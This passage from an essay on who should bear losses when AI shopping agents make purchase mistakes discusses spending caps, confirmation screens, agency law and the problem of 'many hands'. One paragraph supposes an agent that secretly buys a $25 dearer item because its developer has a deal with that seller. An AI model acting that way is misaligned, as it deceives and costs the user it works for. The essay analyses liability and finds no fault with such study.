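OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within a spending cap, a category of goods or a period of time. These limits would prevent the worst losses, but an agent could still buy a $60 Saturday ticket for the wrong train without exceeding any of them. Treating a cap the user set in March as her consent to that mistake in June would be unreasonable.

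A sensible rule would hold the user responsible for errors that the screen showed clearly, and the developer responsible for errors that the screen didn't show and for attacks that disguised the payment. Courts could come close to this rule under existing law, since in most states they reduce a negligence award by the claimant's share of the blame. They would still lack figures on how often real users miss errors on these screens.

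### Who should pay?

One view treats the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did when it applied hacking law to Comet. The user chose the agent, gave it the task and benefits from its work. Sellers also need to rely on the orders they receive. Riedl and Desai point out that if people could keep their agents' good bargains and reject the bad ones, nobody would want to deal with agents. That is a strong reason to let the railway keep its $60 but a weak reason to excuse the developer, since someone whose drill explodes can still sue its manufacturer.

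Another view is that the developer should bear the loss, because it can fix a fault once for every user, sees failures across millions of tasks and can spread the cost through its prices. The objection is that a developer such as OpenAI can't know when a user has given the wrong instruction, for example by typing "Saturday" by mistake.

The law of human agents divides such losses between the agent and the principal. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), a principal allows an agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery. If the agent spends $150, he has to pay the extra $50 himself. Software has no money, so a person or company has to pay it. Desai and Riedl therefore don't want courts to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They use it instead as a list of harms for developers to prevent.

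One of those harms is disloyalty. Suppose the agent finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the developer has a deal with that seller. The user has lost $25 and will probably never find out. A human agent who did this would be breaching his duty of loyalty. The developer should bear this loss, because it created the conflict of interest and only it knows about the deal.

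Kolt describes the general difficulty as a problem of "many hands". Several companies build, supply and run an agent, and each can blame the others. He quotes a warning that dividing the loss by degree of control, the obvious answer, would let a company escape liability by controlling less.

To avoid this, responsibility should depend on what each party could reasonably have controlled, whether or not it did. A developer that left out a confirmation step it could have enforced would be as responsible as one whose confirmation step failed. The travel agency would be responsible for the code it wrote and the safeguards it switched off, and the model provider for weaknesses that no customer could have found. The user would be responsible for her instructions and for whatever she could plainly see.

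For small purchases, even that much law may be unnecessary. If an agent buys the wrong $60 ticket once in a thousand purchases, refunding every such error would cost its developer an average of six cents per purchase. Some users would lie about what they had asked for, but the developer could check the request it has on file. A developer that trusts its test results could guarantee these refunds now, without waiting for a court ruling.
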